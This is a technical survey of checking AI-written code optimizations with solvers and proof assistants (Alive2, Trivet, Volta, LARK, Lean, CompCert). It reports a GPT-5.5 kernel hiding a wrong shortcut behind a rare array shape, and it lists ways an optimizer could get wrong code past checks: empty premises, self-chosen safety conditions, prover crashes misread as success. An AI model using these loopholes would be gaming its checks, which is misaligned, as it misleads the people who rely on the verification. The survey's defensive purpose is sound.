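The operation >> 31 shifts the bits of *x* 31 places to the right and fills the empty places with copies of the sign bit. The symbol ~ flips every bit, and & keeps a 1 only where both numbers have a 1.

The validator turns both programs into formulas and asks a solver for an *x* with *r*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*). A common method treats *x* as 32 separate yes-or-no variables, *x*₀ to *x*₃₁, where *x*₃₁ is the sign bit and equals 1 for negative numbers. In the reference program, output bit *i* is 0 if *x*₃₁ is 1, and *x*ᵢ otherwise, which is the same as

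*x*ᵢ AND NOT *x*₃₁.

In the candidate, the shift produces 32 copies of *x*₃₁, the flip turns each into NOT *x*₃₁, and & combines each with *x*ᵢ. Each output bit has the same formula as in the original program, so the solver reports that no *x* makes the programs differ. This proves the rewrite correct for all 4.3 billion inputs without running it.

If the candidate returns its input unchanged, output bit *i* differs from the reference whenever *x*₃₁ and *x*ᵢ are both 1. The solver might return the counterexample *x* = −1, for which the reference gives 0 and the candidate gives −1. Anyone can check this by running both programs on −1.

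The solver also finds the shortcut when it is behind a guard. Suppose the candidate returns its input only when an array has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, as GPT-5.5's kernel did. Random tests would almost never pick that shape, but the guard only gives the solver two more equations to satisfy. The solver sets the rows to 4,096, the columns to 393,216 and *x* to a negative number. Replacing the guard's branch with arithmetic can defeat a coverage report, but the solver still finds the shortcut because the arithmetic is part of the formula.

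### Alive2 and its limits

Alive2 is the standard validator for LLVM. It works on LLVM's intermediate form, a low-level language into which compilers translate a program before optimizing it, and uses a general-purpose solver called Z3. Alive2 checks refinement, with an added rule for a special value called *poison*. An LLVM operation can be marked with an assumption, such as that an addition never overflows, and it produces poison if the assumption is false. Poison spreads through later calculations and causes undefined behavior if, for example, the program uses it to choose a branch. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that if the old program returns poison, the new one may return anything but must not cause undefined behavior.

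The result therefore depends on what is guaranteed about each operation. If a compiler replaces the overflow check `x + 100 < x` with "false", Alive2 accepts the change when the addition is marked as never overflowing. Without that guarantee, *x* = 2,147,483,647 is a counterexample.

LLVM's developers use Alive2 to check proposed optimizations before accepting them. Liao and colleagues collected rewrites from LLVM's GitHub repository, including 30 incorrect ones that had no loops and used fixed-size numbers. Alive2 found a counterexample for 29 of those 30, typically in about a tenth of a second.

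Alive2 is less reliable at proving that correct rewrites are correct. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers bit by bit means combining 1,024 pairs of bits, and the resulting formula hides the algebra that would make a proof short. For example, dividing *x* by *y*, rounding down and multiplying by *y* again never gives more than *x*, but Alive2 could not confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. Longer time limits rarely help. In an earlier study by Alive2's developers, raising the limit from one minute to five gave less than 5% more results. Alive2 also checks one number size at a time, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit numbers.

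Loops are a greater concern when an optimizer searches for any code that passes the checks. Alive2 *unrolls* each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body, and leaves longer runs unchecked. Suppose a validator unrolls eight times and a ReLU candidate processes only the first eight numbers of an array. The validator accepts the candidate because it is correct on every array the validator checks. The candidate is also far faster than ReLU on long arrays. A higher limit makes the formulas harder to solve and still leaves longer arrays unchecked.

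### Searching with tests and proving the winner

Proofs take much longer than tests, so an optimizer cannot prove every candidate it tries. STOKE, a system from 2013 that searched for faster sequences of machine instructions, used tests during the search and validated the result afterward, as Ye and colleagues describe. A loop built on this pattern has four steps:

1. Run a candidate on the tests and discard it if it fails.
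2. Time the candidates that pass.
3. Try to prove the fastest one correct.
4. If the solver finds a counterexample, add it to the tests and continue searching.

If the tests contain only numbers from [0, 1), a ReLU candidate that simply returns its input reaches the third step. There the solver returns −1 as a counterexample, which is added to the tests, so any later candidate that does the same thing fails in the first step. Reusing the same tests thousands of times is harmless in this loop because a candidate that passes them must still be proved correct.

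Several AI optimizers use Alive2 this way. LLM-VeriOpt, presented at the compiler conference CGO in 2026, also uses it during reinforcement learning, so that the model's training depends on proofs as well as tests. LLM-Vectorizer rewrites loops to process several numbers at once. According to Ye and colleagues, Alive2 accepts only 38.2% of its test programs. The rest may still be correct, since Alive2 has the most trouble with loops.

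A single proof can also cover a whole family of rewrites. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, describe LPG, which starts from one example such as

((*x* ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 ⇒ (*x* & 94) ⊕ 53,

where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. A language model replaces the particular numbers with symbols and proposes the condition under which the rewrite holds:

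((*x* ⊕ *C*₁) & *C*₂) ⊕ *C*₃ ⇒ (*x* & *C*₂) ⊕ *C*₄, if *C*₄ = (*C*₁ & *C*₂) ⊕ *C*₃.

The example fits, because 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53. Alive2 checks the general rule, and its feedback helps the model correct a rule that fails. LPG generalized 90 of 102 rewrites. Of the 81 that involved only integers, it generalized 74, while Hydra, an earlier system without a language model, generalized 35. A compiler can apply a proved rule without a new proof each time, as long as programmers implement the rule and its condition correctly.

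### Letting a language model write the proof

A solver like Z3 has to find the whole proof itself, while a proof assistant such as Lean only has to check a proof that someone else wrote. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step and rejects any that are wrong, so a language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a validator that combines GPT-5.5 with Lean. An ordinary program first outlines the proof, listing the ways either version could overflow, divide by zero or otherwise misbehave, and settles the cases where the old version's behavior is undefined. The model completes the proof by showing that the outputs are equal and that the new version adds no undefined behavior. In parallel, the model proposes inputs on which the rewrite might fail, and Lean checks those too. Trivet stops when Lean confirms either a proof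 or a counterexample.

Proofs by induction remove the limit on loops. One test program divides *n* by *a*, rounds down, and then divides the result by *b* by subtracting *b* repeatedly and counting the subtractions in *q*. The optimized version divides *n* by *ab* once. For *n* = 100, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the loop starts at 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and 100/12 also rounds down to 8. Let *x* be what remains at any point, and let ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop:

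*q* + ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ = ⌊*n*/(*ab*)⌋.

The equation holds at the start, when *q* is 0 and *x* is ⌊*n*/*a*⌋, because rounding down twice gives the same result as rounding down once. Each subtraction raises *q* by 1 and lowers ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ by 1, so the equation still holds after any number of subtractions. The loop stops when *x* is less than *b*, which makes ⌊*x*/*b*⌋ equal to 0, so *q* equals the optimized program's answer.

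Trivet proved all 74 correct rewrites in its test set and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Many of its proofs held for every number size at once. Of the 30 correct rewrites with fixed sizes and no loops, Trivet proved all and Alive2 proved 20. That comparison favors Trivet, because Liao and colleagues chose half of the 30 to be hard for solvers. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per rewrite and Trivet took about eight minutes.

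Trivet left only one case undecided, a rewrite that replaces a loop that adds *x* to a total *n* times with the product *x* × *n*. The two differ when *n* is 0 and *x* is poison, because the loop never uses *x* and returns 0, while the product is poison. Trivet handles only integer operations and simple loops, so it cannot yet check rewrites that involve memory or floating-point arithmetic.

### Proving GPU kernels equal for fixed sizes

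GPU kernels are harder to verify because thousands of threads run at once and fast kernels rearrange arithmetic in ways that change the rounding. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) handles both problems with a validator called Volta, which runs the kernels on symbols instead of numbers and treats arithmetic as exact.

For example, the softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

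*y*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

Fast attention kernels subtract the largest number, *M*, from every *x* before taking exponentials. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*M*), so the result is the same in exact arithmetic. Volta derives a formula for each output of both kernels, rewrites the formulas in a standard form, and compares them. The solver Z3 could not prove the same equations for attention kernels unless the two sides were already identical.

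Volta also checks for *data races*. A *barrier* is a point where each thread waits for the others. A data race occurs when one thread writes to a memory location that another thread uses, with no barrier between the two accesses, so the result can depend on which thread goes first. Volta runs the threads one after another up to each barrier and records what they read and write. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one order of execution has no race or deadlock, every order gives the same result.

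An Nvidia tutorial on summing arrays presents seven successively faster kernels. Volta proved the first four equivalent and rejected the last three for data races. Those three relied on groups of 32 threads executing in lockstep, a technique that Nvidia later deprecated. Volta also verified three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code and a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds until it was about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch.

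While working on the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues noticed that current GPUs let a program read past the end of an array in shared memory. In their example, 64 threads read from an array of 48 numbers. The 16 extra threads get zeros and never use them, so tests pass. Volta reports an error because future GPUs may not allow such reads.

Volta can verify a kernel only when the array sizes, the number of threads, and the outcome of every branch are known in advance, so each proof covers one configuration. If a ReLU kernel contained GPT-5.5's shortcut, Volta would reject it at the guarded shape and accept it at any other shape. As with differential testing, the tester must check every configuration in use and send inputs with any other configuration to the reference program.

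### LARK's three proof stages

Volta compares two kernels, so its reference program must itself be a correct GPU kernel. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) add in *LARK* that Volta's evaluation compared only the first *block* (group of threads) of each kernel, which is enough only if all blocks behave alike. Their system, released in November 2026, compares a kernel with its PyTorch reference and produces a Lean proof for every block.

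Before any kernel arrives, people define a simplified GPU and each of its operations in Lean. An ordinary program then translates the kernel's text into those definitions, and the proof has three stages:

1. *Race freedom.* Between one barrier and the next, no thread may write to a location that another thread reads or writes. The remaining stages can then treat the threads as running one at a time.
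2. *Segmentation.* An AI agent reorganizes the list of instructions into loops and blocks and proves that the reorganized version behaves the same.
3. *Equivalence.* Agents prove, segment by segment, that the reorganized version computes what the PyTorch program computes.

The second stage gives the agents loops to reason about instead of repeated instructions. When Zhang and colleagues skipped this stage for an attention kernel, the agent needed 29% more input overall. For two simpler kernels, skipping it reduced the input needed.

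They tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks. Every model had to verify the same kernels. The table shows how many of 12 single-operation kernels each model proved in Nvidia's low-level language PTX, in Nvidia's CUDA and in AMD's HIP:

| Model | PTX | CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 |

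The two weakest models proved only kernels that process each number separately, such as ReLU. Of five harder PTX kernels that combine several operations, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all and GLM 5.3 proved one. A kernel could be both provable and fast. All 17 PTX kernels in the tests beat PyTorch's default mode, and 14 beat its compiled mode, though the arrays were small.

LARK also rejected all 42 mutants that Zhang and colleagues made by changing one detail of a ReLU, softmax or matrix multiplication kernel. Lean cannot prove a false theorem, so the mutants mainly tested whether the theorem constrained the output enough to exclude them. A race check caught 10 mutants, and simpler checks during translation caught 11. In 18 cases an AI analysis of the failed proof showed that the mutant computed a different function, and the other three needed assumptions that the task did not allow.

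LARK then verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used libraries such as vLLM, which runs language models. In adapting them, Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the meaning of nine of the ten, for example by reading a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The proofs therefore apply to the adapted kernels, not to the code the libraries ship.

The tenth, a softmax kernel from the project llm.c, had a data race that is also in the original code. In its last pass, one thread can read an output cell while another thread writes to it. The reading thread discards the value, so the output is still correct, and tests comparing outputs would not find the race. A one-line change removed the race, and LARK then verified the kernel.

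### What LARK assumes

Each LARK proof depends on eight assumptions that are the same for every kernel, so people can review them in advance:

- Arithmetic is exact, and for race-free kernels, running the threads in turn gives the same result as running them together. The second part is a known theorem that Zhang and colleagues did not prove in Lean.
- The Lean definition of each GPU operation matches the hardware. They compared the two on random inputs, which exposed an exponential defined with the wrong base.
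- One particular instruction sequence acts as a barrier for all blocks.
- Four rounded constants and the GPU's approximate instructions stand for exact values.
- The Lean version of the PyTorch program matches the original. An agent writes it, and LARK tests it on random inputs.
- The definitions of where the inputs lie in memory, and where to read the outputs, are right.
- The code that turns the translated kernel back into text, to confirm that LARK read it correctly, works.
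- Lean, its three standard axioms and its supporting software are sound.

The task adds the kernel's list of arguments and its launch settings, and LARK prints them with the result.

### Proving that a faster function equals the old one

In an October 2026 study, Ye and colleagues used Lean as both the programming language and the proof language. For each function *f*, an agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol) had to write a faster function *f*′ and prove that *f* = *f*′.

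An optimizer that writes its own proofs may find ways to get a false one accepted. The researchers guarded against this with four checks:

- The candidate must build in a fresh copy of the project with the reference program unchanged, so the agent cannot edit the function it has to match.
- The proof may use only Lean's standard axioms. This rules out new assumptions and Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
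- The candidate must be ordinary Lean code. Lean lets a programmer attach a second implementation to a definition, which would allow an agent to prove one program and run another.
- Lean's kernel must check every step, without relying on the result of running compiled code.

On Verina, a set of 189 short functions, the agent produced faster, proved versions of 156. Most gains were small, with a median speedup of 1.117 over all 189, though 71 functions became more than 1.25 times as fast. A few very large speedups raised the geometric mean to 1.851. The three largest, up to 128,292-fold, came from replacing summation loops with formulas. Lean's standard whole numbers have no size limit, so the overflow that makes this rewrite wrong in C++ need not arise.

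Another function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the largest number of elements that can be kept in their original order so that each is larger than the one before. The old version tried both keeping and skipping each element, so each additional element in an increasing list doubled the work. The new version stores the best length starting at each position and ran about 4,500 times as fast. To prove the two versions equivalent, the agent had to relate the stored lengths to the old function's results for every remaining part of the list and every possible previous element.

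Some proofs show that a function can return early without changing its result. For example, one function looks for an element that makes up more than half of a list. The old version counted every element first, and the new one returns as soon as any element's count passes half the list's length. This is safe because two different elements cannot each make up more than half of the list, which the agent proved as part of its argument.

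### Optimizing whole applications in Lean

Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate 40 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. They checked the translations with the testing methods from earlier sections. Three agents translated each program in different ways. Three others used differential testing, coverage-guided fuzzing and mutation testing to write tests for rare options, error messages and cases where the translations disagreed. An ordinary program then chose the translation that agreed best with the original. Repair agents fixed its failures, and the ordinary program kept a fix only if every test that had passed before still passed. It also checked the translation for stored answers and calls to the original program.

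The translations passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the original programs passed (16,345 of 18,642). Translations by a single agent passed 68.17%. Removing mutation testing lowered the full system's pass rate by about 10 percentage points, and removing coverage guidance lowered it by nearly as much. The translation of 7-Zip, an archive program with about 253,000 lines of code, passed only 62.74%.

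The researchers optimized 17 of the translated programs. The agent proved that 92 rewrites preserved behavior, and all were faster than the functions they replaced, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.864. In one program, originally written in Go, a function cleaned up the same search tags for every document. Cleaning them once made the function 5.45 times as fast, and about twice as fast as the Go version. Whole applications gained less, because the rewritten functions accounted for only part of the running time. The programs ran faster in 47 of 51 scenarios, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.12.

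The optimized Lean versions remained far slower than the original code, so no one would use them to replace it. The proofs also compare each new function with the translated one, so any mistake in the translation remains. The study is strong evidence that agents can optimize code while proving that its behavior is unchanged, but so far the method is practical mainly for code already in Lean. Ye and colleagues suggest a way to extend it to Rust. An existing tool, Aeneas, translates part of Rust into Lean, so an agent could rewrite a Rust function and prove that the Lean translations of both versions are equal. The program would still run as Rust, at full speed, but the proof would depend on Aeneas translating both versions correctly.

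### What proofs cost

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the cost for larger programs. Their system, EquiVM, has an agent prove that a smart contract, a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain, follows a readable description of its behavior. Agents proved 35 contracts that people had written for real use. For nine of them, the researchers recorded the time and the human help each one took. Four needed only the initial instructions, and the rest needed a handful of human inputs. The table compares the costs across systems:

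| System | Programs | Time or cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Alive2 | Easy LLVM rewrites | Under 1 second |
| Volta | GPU kernels of fixed size | Under 3 minutes |
| Trivet | LLVM rewrites without loops | About 11 minutes and $1.50 |
| LARK with GLM 5.3 | Single-operation GPU kernels | About $73, including failed attempts |
| EquiVM | Nine smart contracts | 6 to 35 hours |

A company that runs one kernel on thousands of GPUs could easily justify spending $73 on a proof. But an optimizer that tried to prove each of 1,000 candidates at that price would spend $73,000, so it makes sense to test the candidates first and prove only the best.

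Proofs also need maintenance when the program changes. In one EquiVM experiment, an agent took under two hours to repair a proof after the source code changed, compared with eighteen hours for the original proof.

### Why a failed proof is not a refutation

An attempt to prove that a rewrite preserves behavior can produce a proof, a counterexample or neither. A counterexample shows that the rewrite changes behavior, but an inconclusive attempt does not. The validator may have run out of time, the program may use a feature that the validator does not support, or the theorem may be stronger than any caller needs.

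Trivet provides direct evidence that a proof attempt can fail even when the rewrite is correct. The same model proved all 60 of the correct loop-free rewrites with the prepared outline, but only 47 without it.

LARK's failures also mostly reflect the difficulty of the proof. No model could prove the batched matrix multiplication kernel in PTX or CUDA, but GLM 5.3 proved the HIP version, which has fewer threads to coordinate. GLM 5.3 proved one matrix-vector kernel in PTX but not in CUDA, where the theorem was the same but the compiled code was more complicated. llm.c's softmax kernel failed because of a real race, but its outputs were correct.

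A language model's explanation of a failed proof is not a reliable substitute for a counterexample. The models that analyzed LARK's failures three times identified a correct kernel as the cause. A second model reviewed 20 of their verdicts and disputed 11.

An optimizer that accepts only proved candidates will therefore reject some that are correct and fast, and it will favor changes that are easy to prove. This sacrifices speed but not correctness, unless a weaker check can approve candidates that the prover could not prove. Ye and colleagues cite T-LLM, which pairs a bounded checker with a language model as judge and has a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. If such a judge decides the cases that a prover cannot, an optimizer can benefit from writing code too complicated to prove.

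## What a proof still leaves to trust

A proof covers every input, but it is about formulas that represent the two programs, a model of the machine that runs them, and a definition of what counts as their output. The candidate itself runs as machine code on a real processor, alongside other software. The *trusted base* is everything the proof relies on but does not prove. An optimizer that must prove each candidate correct before accepting it can still accept a faster, wrong program if an error in the trusted base makes that program provable.

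### Five conditions behind every proof

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea of a trusted base to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. The survey divides this base into formal models of parts such as the processor, unmodeled parts such as the operating system, and the tools that check the proof.

For an optimizer, it helps to write the theorem out. Let *S* be the specification, *P* a premise about the input, and *M*(*c*, *x*) the output that the machine model predicts when candidate *c* runs on input *x*. A typical theorem is

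for every *x*, if *P*(*x*), then *M*(*c*, *x*) = *S*(*x*).

The people who set the task want the real machine to produce the intended output for every valid input. The theorem guarantees this only under five further conditions:

1. *The specification is right and complete.* *S*(*x*) is the intended output, and it includes every effect that callers rely on.
2. *The premise covers the valid inputs.* If *P*(*x*) is never true, the theorem holds for every *c*.
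3. *The model matches the machine.* The processor does what *M* predicts.
4. *The surrounding code works.* Unproved code delivers *x* to the candidate and passes on its output.
5. *The checker accepts only valid proofs.*

A ReLU that returns its input unchanged could be accepted in any of these cases. The specification might require only that the output have the same shape as the input. The proof's premise might exclude negative numbers, or its model might treat every number as unsigned. Unproved launch code might send some arrays to a different kernel from the proved one. Or a build script might report success because the prover crashed before it found the error.

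### Theorems that hold emptily

An "if" statement with a false premise is true, whatever follows it. Suppose a theorem about a GPU kernel assumes that the input and output arrays occupy separate memory, but also assumes, by mistake, that both start at the same address. No starting state satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem has no counterexample and is provable for any kernel, including one that does nothing.

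An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and a contradictory one makes every theorem provable. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives the example of a programmer who means to declare a whole number below 10 but types "below 0". Whole numbers here start at 0, so the declaration falsely claims that such a number exists, and the programmer can then prove anything, including that a wrong rewrite is correct. Requiring a short proof that the declared number exists prevents this. The programmer would try to give an example, such as 0 for "below 10", and would discover the typo on finding that no whole number is below 0.

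A proof's premise can be satisfiable and still exclude inputs that matter, such as negative numbers for ReLU. It is therefore more useful to check that every valid input satisfies the premise. For LARK's GPU proofs, Zhang and colleagues proved that every input has a starting machine state that satisfies the premise.

### Where CompCert's bugs were

CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, shows how these conditions fail in practice. Csmith's developers spent about six processor-years testing it with random programs. The first silent error they found was in this function:

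`int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The expression `1 && x` is a signed integer, either 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert's code for PowerPC processors returned 0, as an unsigned comparison would. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, the part of the compiler that reads the source code. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

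Two more bugs came from the model of the processor, which left out a limit on the numbers an instruction can hold. CompCert produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory. The instruction stores this amount as −44,432, but its 16-bit field cannot hold a value below −32,768. The assembler, which turns the instructions into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

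Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the optimization passes that CompCert's proof covered, although it found such bugs in every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only tested compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. Six processor-years of random tests cannot rule out rare errors, but the same tests exposed hundreds of bugs in other compilers.

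*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what CompCert's users still have to trust. The list includes the logic of the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), the tools that turn Coq code into a running compiler, the formal definition of C, and the unproved part of the front end. It also includes the code that expands shorthand instructions into real ones, and CompCert's agreement with other compilers about how functions call one another.

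Monniaux and Boulmé looked for past errors in all of these parts of CompCert and two of its variants. Like the Csmith team, they found none in the verified parts. Most of the errors they did find were in the last step, where unproved code expands and prints the instructions. One variant printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. The compiler used "nand" only for a rare pattern, and only randomly generated programs exposed the mistake. A memory-copying routine for four families of processors had a faulty test for overlapping registers, and CompCert produced wrong code without warning.

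These are ordinary programming mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé recommend standard remedies, such as testing every case. They found no bugs caused by the axioms or the conversion of Coq code, although these receive much of the academic attention. Users can also use only the proved part of the compiler. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant safety software that uses CompCert but avoids every extension without a proof.

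Two proofs used together also need compatible logics and definitions. Gernot Heiser leads the design of seL4, an operating-system kernel with its own correctness proof. Monniaux and Boulmé quote him as saying that he doesn't compile seL4 with CompCert because the compiler's proof uses a different logic and its definition of C may differ from the one in seL4's proofs. He prefers to validate the code that GCC produces. An optimizer faces the same problem when it proves a function correct in one system and calls it from code proved in another.

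### Wrong models that a new optimization could exploit

Some of the errors that Monniaux and Boulmé describe never harmed anyone, but an optimizer could have turned them into speed.

CompCert's model lists the registers that each shorthand instruction overwrites. For several processors, the list omitted some. Compiled programs still worked because CompCert never kept lasting data in the omitted registers. One of them holds the *return address*, where execution continues after a function ends. Many compilers save time by leaving that address in its register when a function calls no other function. If someone had added this optimization to CompCert for two of the affected processor families, the compiler would have produced wrong code, and all its proofs would still have passed.

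The other error concerned a special instruction on the KVX processor that reads memory and returns 0 if the address is invalid, instead of stopping the program. In the model, the instruction returned 0 for any address outside the program's own data. The real processor checks only whole pages of memory, so a read just past the end of an array may return whatever is stored there. With the faulty model, someone could prove that a loop adding up an array can safely read past the end without a bounds check, since adding 0 doesn't change the sum. The developers fixed the model by making the result of such a read undefined.

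CompCert also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In theory, an optimization that has been proved correct could therefore remove a program's check for a failed request, much as GCC removed the null check in the Linux driver. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no CompCert optimization that does this.

People wrote CompCert's optimizations, and none happened to depend on these errors. An AI optimizer may try thousands of rewrites, and each error makes it possible to prove some faster program correct even though it skips saving an address, checking a bound or handling a failure.

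### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three have machine-checked proofs that their servers follow the protocol for keeping the copies consistent. In more than eight months of reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs:

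| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server deleted its old saved state before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool approved any program if the prover crashed |
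| Protocol | 0 | |

Protocols of this kind are hard to implement. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Three research prototypes are also a small sample, but their lack of protocol bugs agrees with the results for CompCert's optimization passes.

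The parts with the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, which also includes the operating system and the prover. One of the 11 connection bugs was a crash in code generated from the proved part. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

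The specification bug in Chapar was a check that always passed. A test program entered a branch only if a post contained the word "Uploaded", then checked that the post was not empty. It should have checked that the photo belonging to the post had arrived.

IronFleet's specification bug matters most for optimizers. If a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, so a server must remember which requests it has handled. Otherwise, a repeated request to add 1 to a counter adds 2. IronFleet's servers did remember, but the specification did not require it. The researchers changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and that the application could handle repeated requests itself. Either way, an optimizer could have deleted the feature to save time and had its candidate accepted.

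Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that makes random edits, such as deleting a statement, to a function chosen by a person, and then reruns the proof. In three different functions, the tool found edits that switched off the memory of past requests and still passed the proof. This took an average of 18 tries in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in the third. An optimizer that can run a few thousand proof attempts could find such an edit by chance.

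The build tool's bug offers an even easier way to pass. The tool stopped reading the prover's output at the first line that reported zero errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. Running out of memory can also crash a prover, so a candidate complicated enough to exhaust the prover's memory would have passed.

### What exact arithmetic leaves out

LARK and Volta, the two GPU verifiers, treat numbers as exact. This makes it possible to verify kernels that rearrange sums, but it also lets through rewrites that are correct only without rounding. For example, GPT-5.5's one-pass variance formula, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, holds for all real numbers, so it would pass a proof in exact arithmetic. But for 10,000 and 10,001, whose variance is 0.25, the formula gives 0 in float32. The squares become 100,000,000 and 100,020,000, because the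 second rounds down by 1, and their mean is 100,010,000. The square of the mean, 100,010,000.25, also rounds to 100,010,000.

Zhang and colleagues leave rounding and overflow to a separate numerical test, which brings back the problem of choosing inputs. LARK's numbers also exclude NaN, although special values caused most of the failures in Shah and Shrestha's audit.

LARK's model also gives the GPU unlimited memory. The theorem covers only the declared arrays, so it does not rule out a kernel writing outside them.

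### Proofs about the computer's own numbers

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) describes a system that instead proves kernels correct for float32 numbers. Ordinary programs translate the PyTorch reference and the kernel into Lean. A solver tries to prove that the two give identical results, and an AI agent takes over if the solver fails. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that the threads stay within their arrays and do not interfere with one another.

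Two models each attempted 30 KernelBench problems. A problem counted as solved when both proofs succeeded in the same round, and each model had five rounds, not counting kernels that the translator could not read:

| Model | Same results | Safe threads | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 (37%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 (73%) |

Each model made a single attempt at the whole set, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. Safety failures lowered Claude Opus 5's results, mainly on matrix multiplication, where the rules for which thread may access which number are complicated. Some of these failures were gaps in the proof. One kernel was already safe, but VerCors could not confirm it until the model specified the array sizes.

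The stricter arithmetic exposed a mistake in a kernel that ended with ReLU. For three rounds, Claude Opus 5 wrote the step as `y < 0 ? 0 : y`, which returns 0 if *y* is negative and *y* otherwise. Over the real numbers, this is exactly ReLU. But float32 has two zeros, +0 and −0, which compare as equal, so the test −0 < 0 is false and the kernel returned −0 where the reference gives +0. The difference would not affect most callers, although 1 divided by −0 is negative infinity and 1 divided by +0 is positive infinity.

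GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax had a more serious fault. The model used `fmaxf`, a standard library function that ignores NaN, to find the largest number in each row. The reference passes NaN on, so the two give different results on any row that contains one. The proof failed in all five rounds. Claude Opus 5 avoided `fmaxf` and proved its version.

Demanding identical results makes the order in which a sum adds its terms part of the specification, so the proof would reject a fast kernel that reorders the sum, even if its answer were more accurate. Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast kernels, so their pass rates do not reflect this restriction. An optimizer would need something between the two approaches, such as a proof that the rounding error stays below a stated limit, but neither study provides one.

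The system also rejected a correct ReLU. In one round the model wrote `y <= 0 ? 0 : y`, which gives the same output as the reference on every input, but the automatic prover could not prove that it was equivalent to the maximum used in the reference.

### What the float32 proofs still assume

Browne and colleagues' proofs keep a trusted base of their own:

- The solver's answers are correct. Lean does not reconstruct its reasoning.
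- The translation of the kernel is accurate. It replaces parallel threads with a sequential program, which is valid only if the threads do not interfere.
- Both programs use the same exponential function. Lean has no model of the GPU's version, so the proof treats it as an unknown function that gives equal outputs for equal inputs. This can fail if the reference runs on an ordinary processor and the kernel on a GPU.
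- The conditions for thread safety hold when callers use the kernel. The agent writes these conditions itself.

Of the things a proof leaves to trust, the agent's control over the safety conditions is the easiest for an optimizer to exploit. The agent is instructed to use the weakest reasonable conditions, but no check enforces this. It can make a kernel that omits a bounds check provably safe by adding the condition that every array has a length for which the check is unnecessary. If it adds two conditions that cannot both hold, the safety proof applies to no inputs at all.

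The unknown-function assumption worked well in one case. For the ELU operation, GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate exponential. The system treated it as a different unknown function, so the proof failed and the model went back to the ordinary exponential. LARK treats approximate instructions as exact, so its proof would have allowed the substitution, and the numerical test would have had to catch the error.

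### Keeping the optimizer away from the statement

The most important defense is to fix the theorem and the machine model before any candidate exists. The optimizer then supplies only a program and a proof. In LARK, the theorem comes from definitions that people review in advance and from the list of arguments that the task's tests use. An earlier system, ProofWright, had a language model translate the kernel for the prover. If the model mistranslates the kernel, the proof is about a different program. Browne and colleagues also replaced this step.

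The same rule should cover premises. A person or a fixed program should write them, and a separate proof should show that every valid input satisfies them.

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Ye and colleagues, Browne and colleagues, and LARK's developers all accept only proofs that rest on Lean's standard axioms. This check doesn't cover definitions, so a theorem can pass it even if the processor model it describes is faulty.

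Ye and colleagues rechecked each candidate in a clean copy of the project, and LARK exports each proof as a separate Lean project for the same purpose. Coq comes with a second checker that is partly independent of the first. The acceptance script needs tests too. Fonseca and colleagues ran verifiers on programs that should fail and checked that each one did, which exposed the build tool's bug. A script that requires an explicit report of success, and treats a crash, a timeout or an unfamiliar message as failure, would have avoided that bug.

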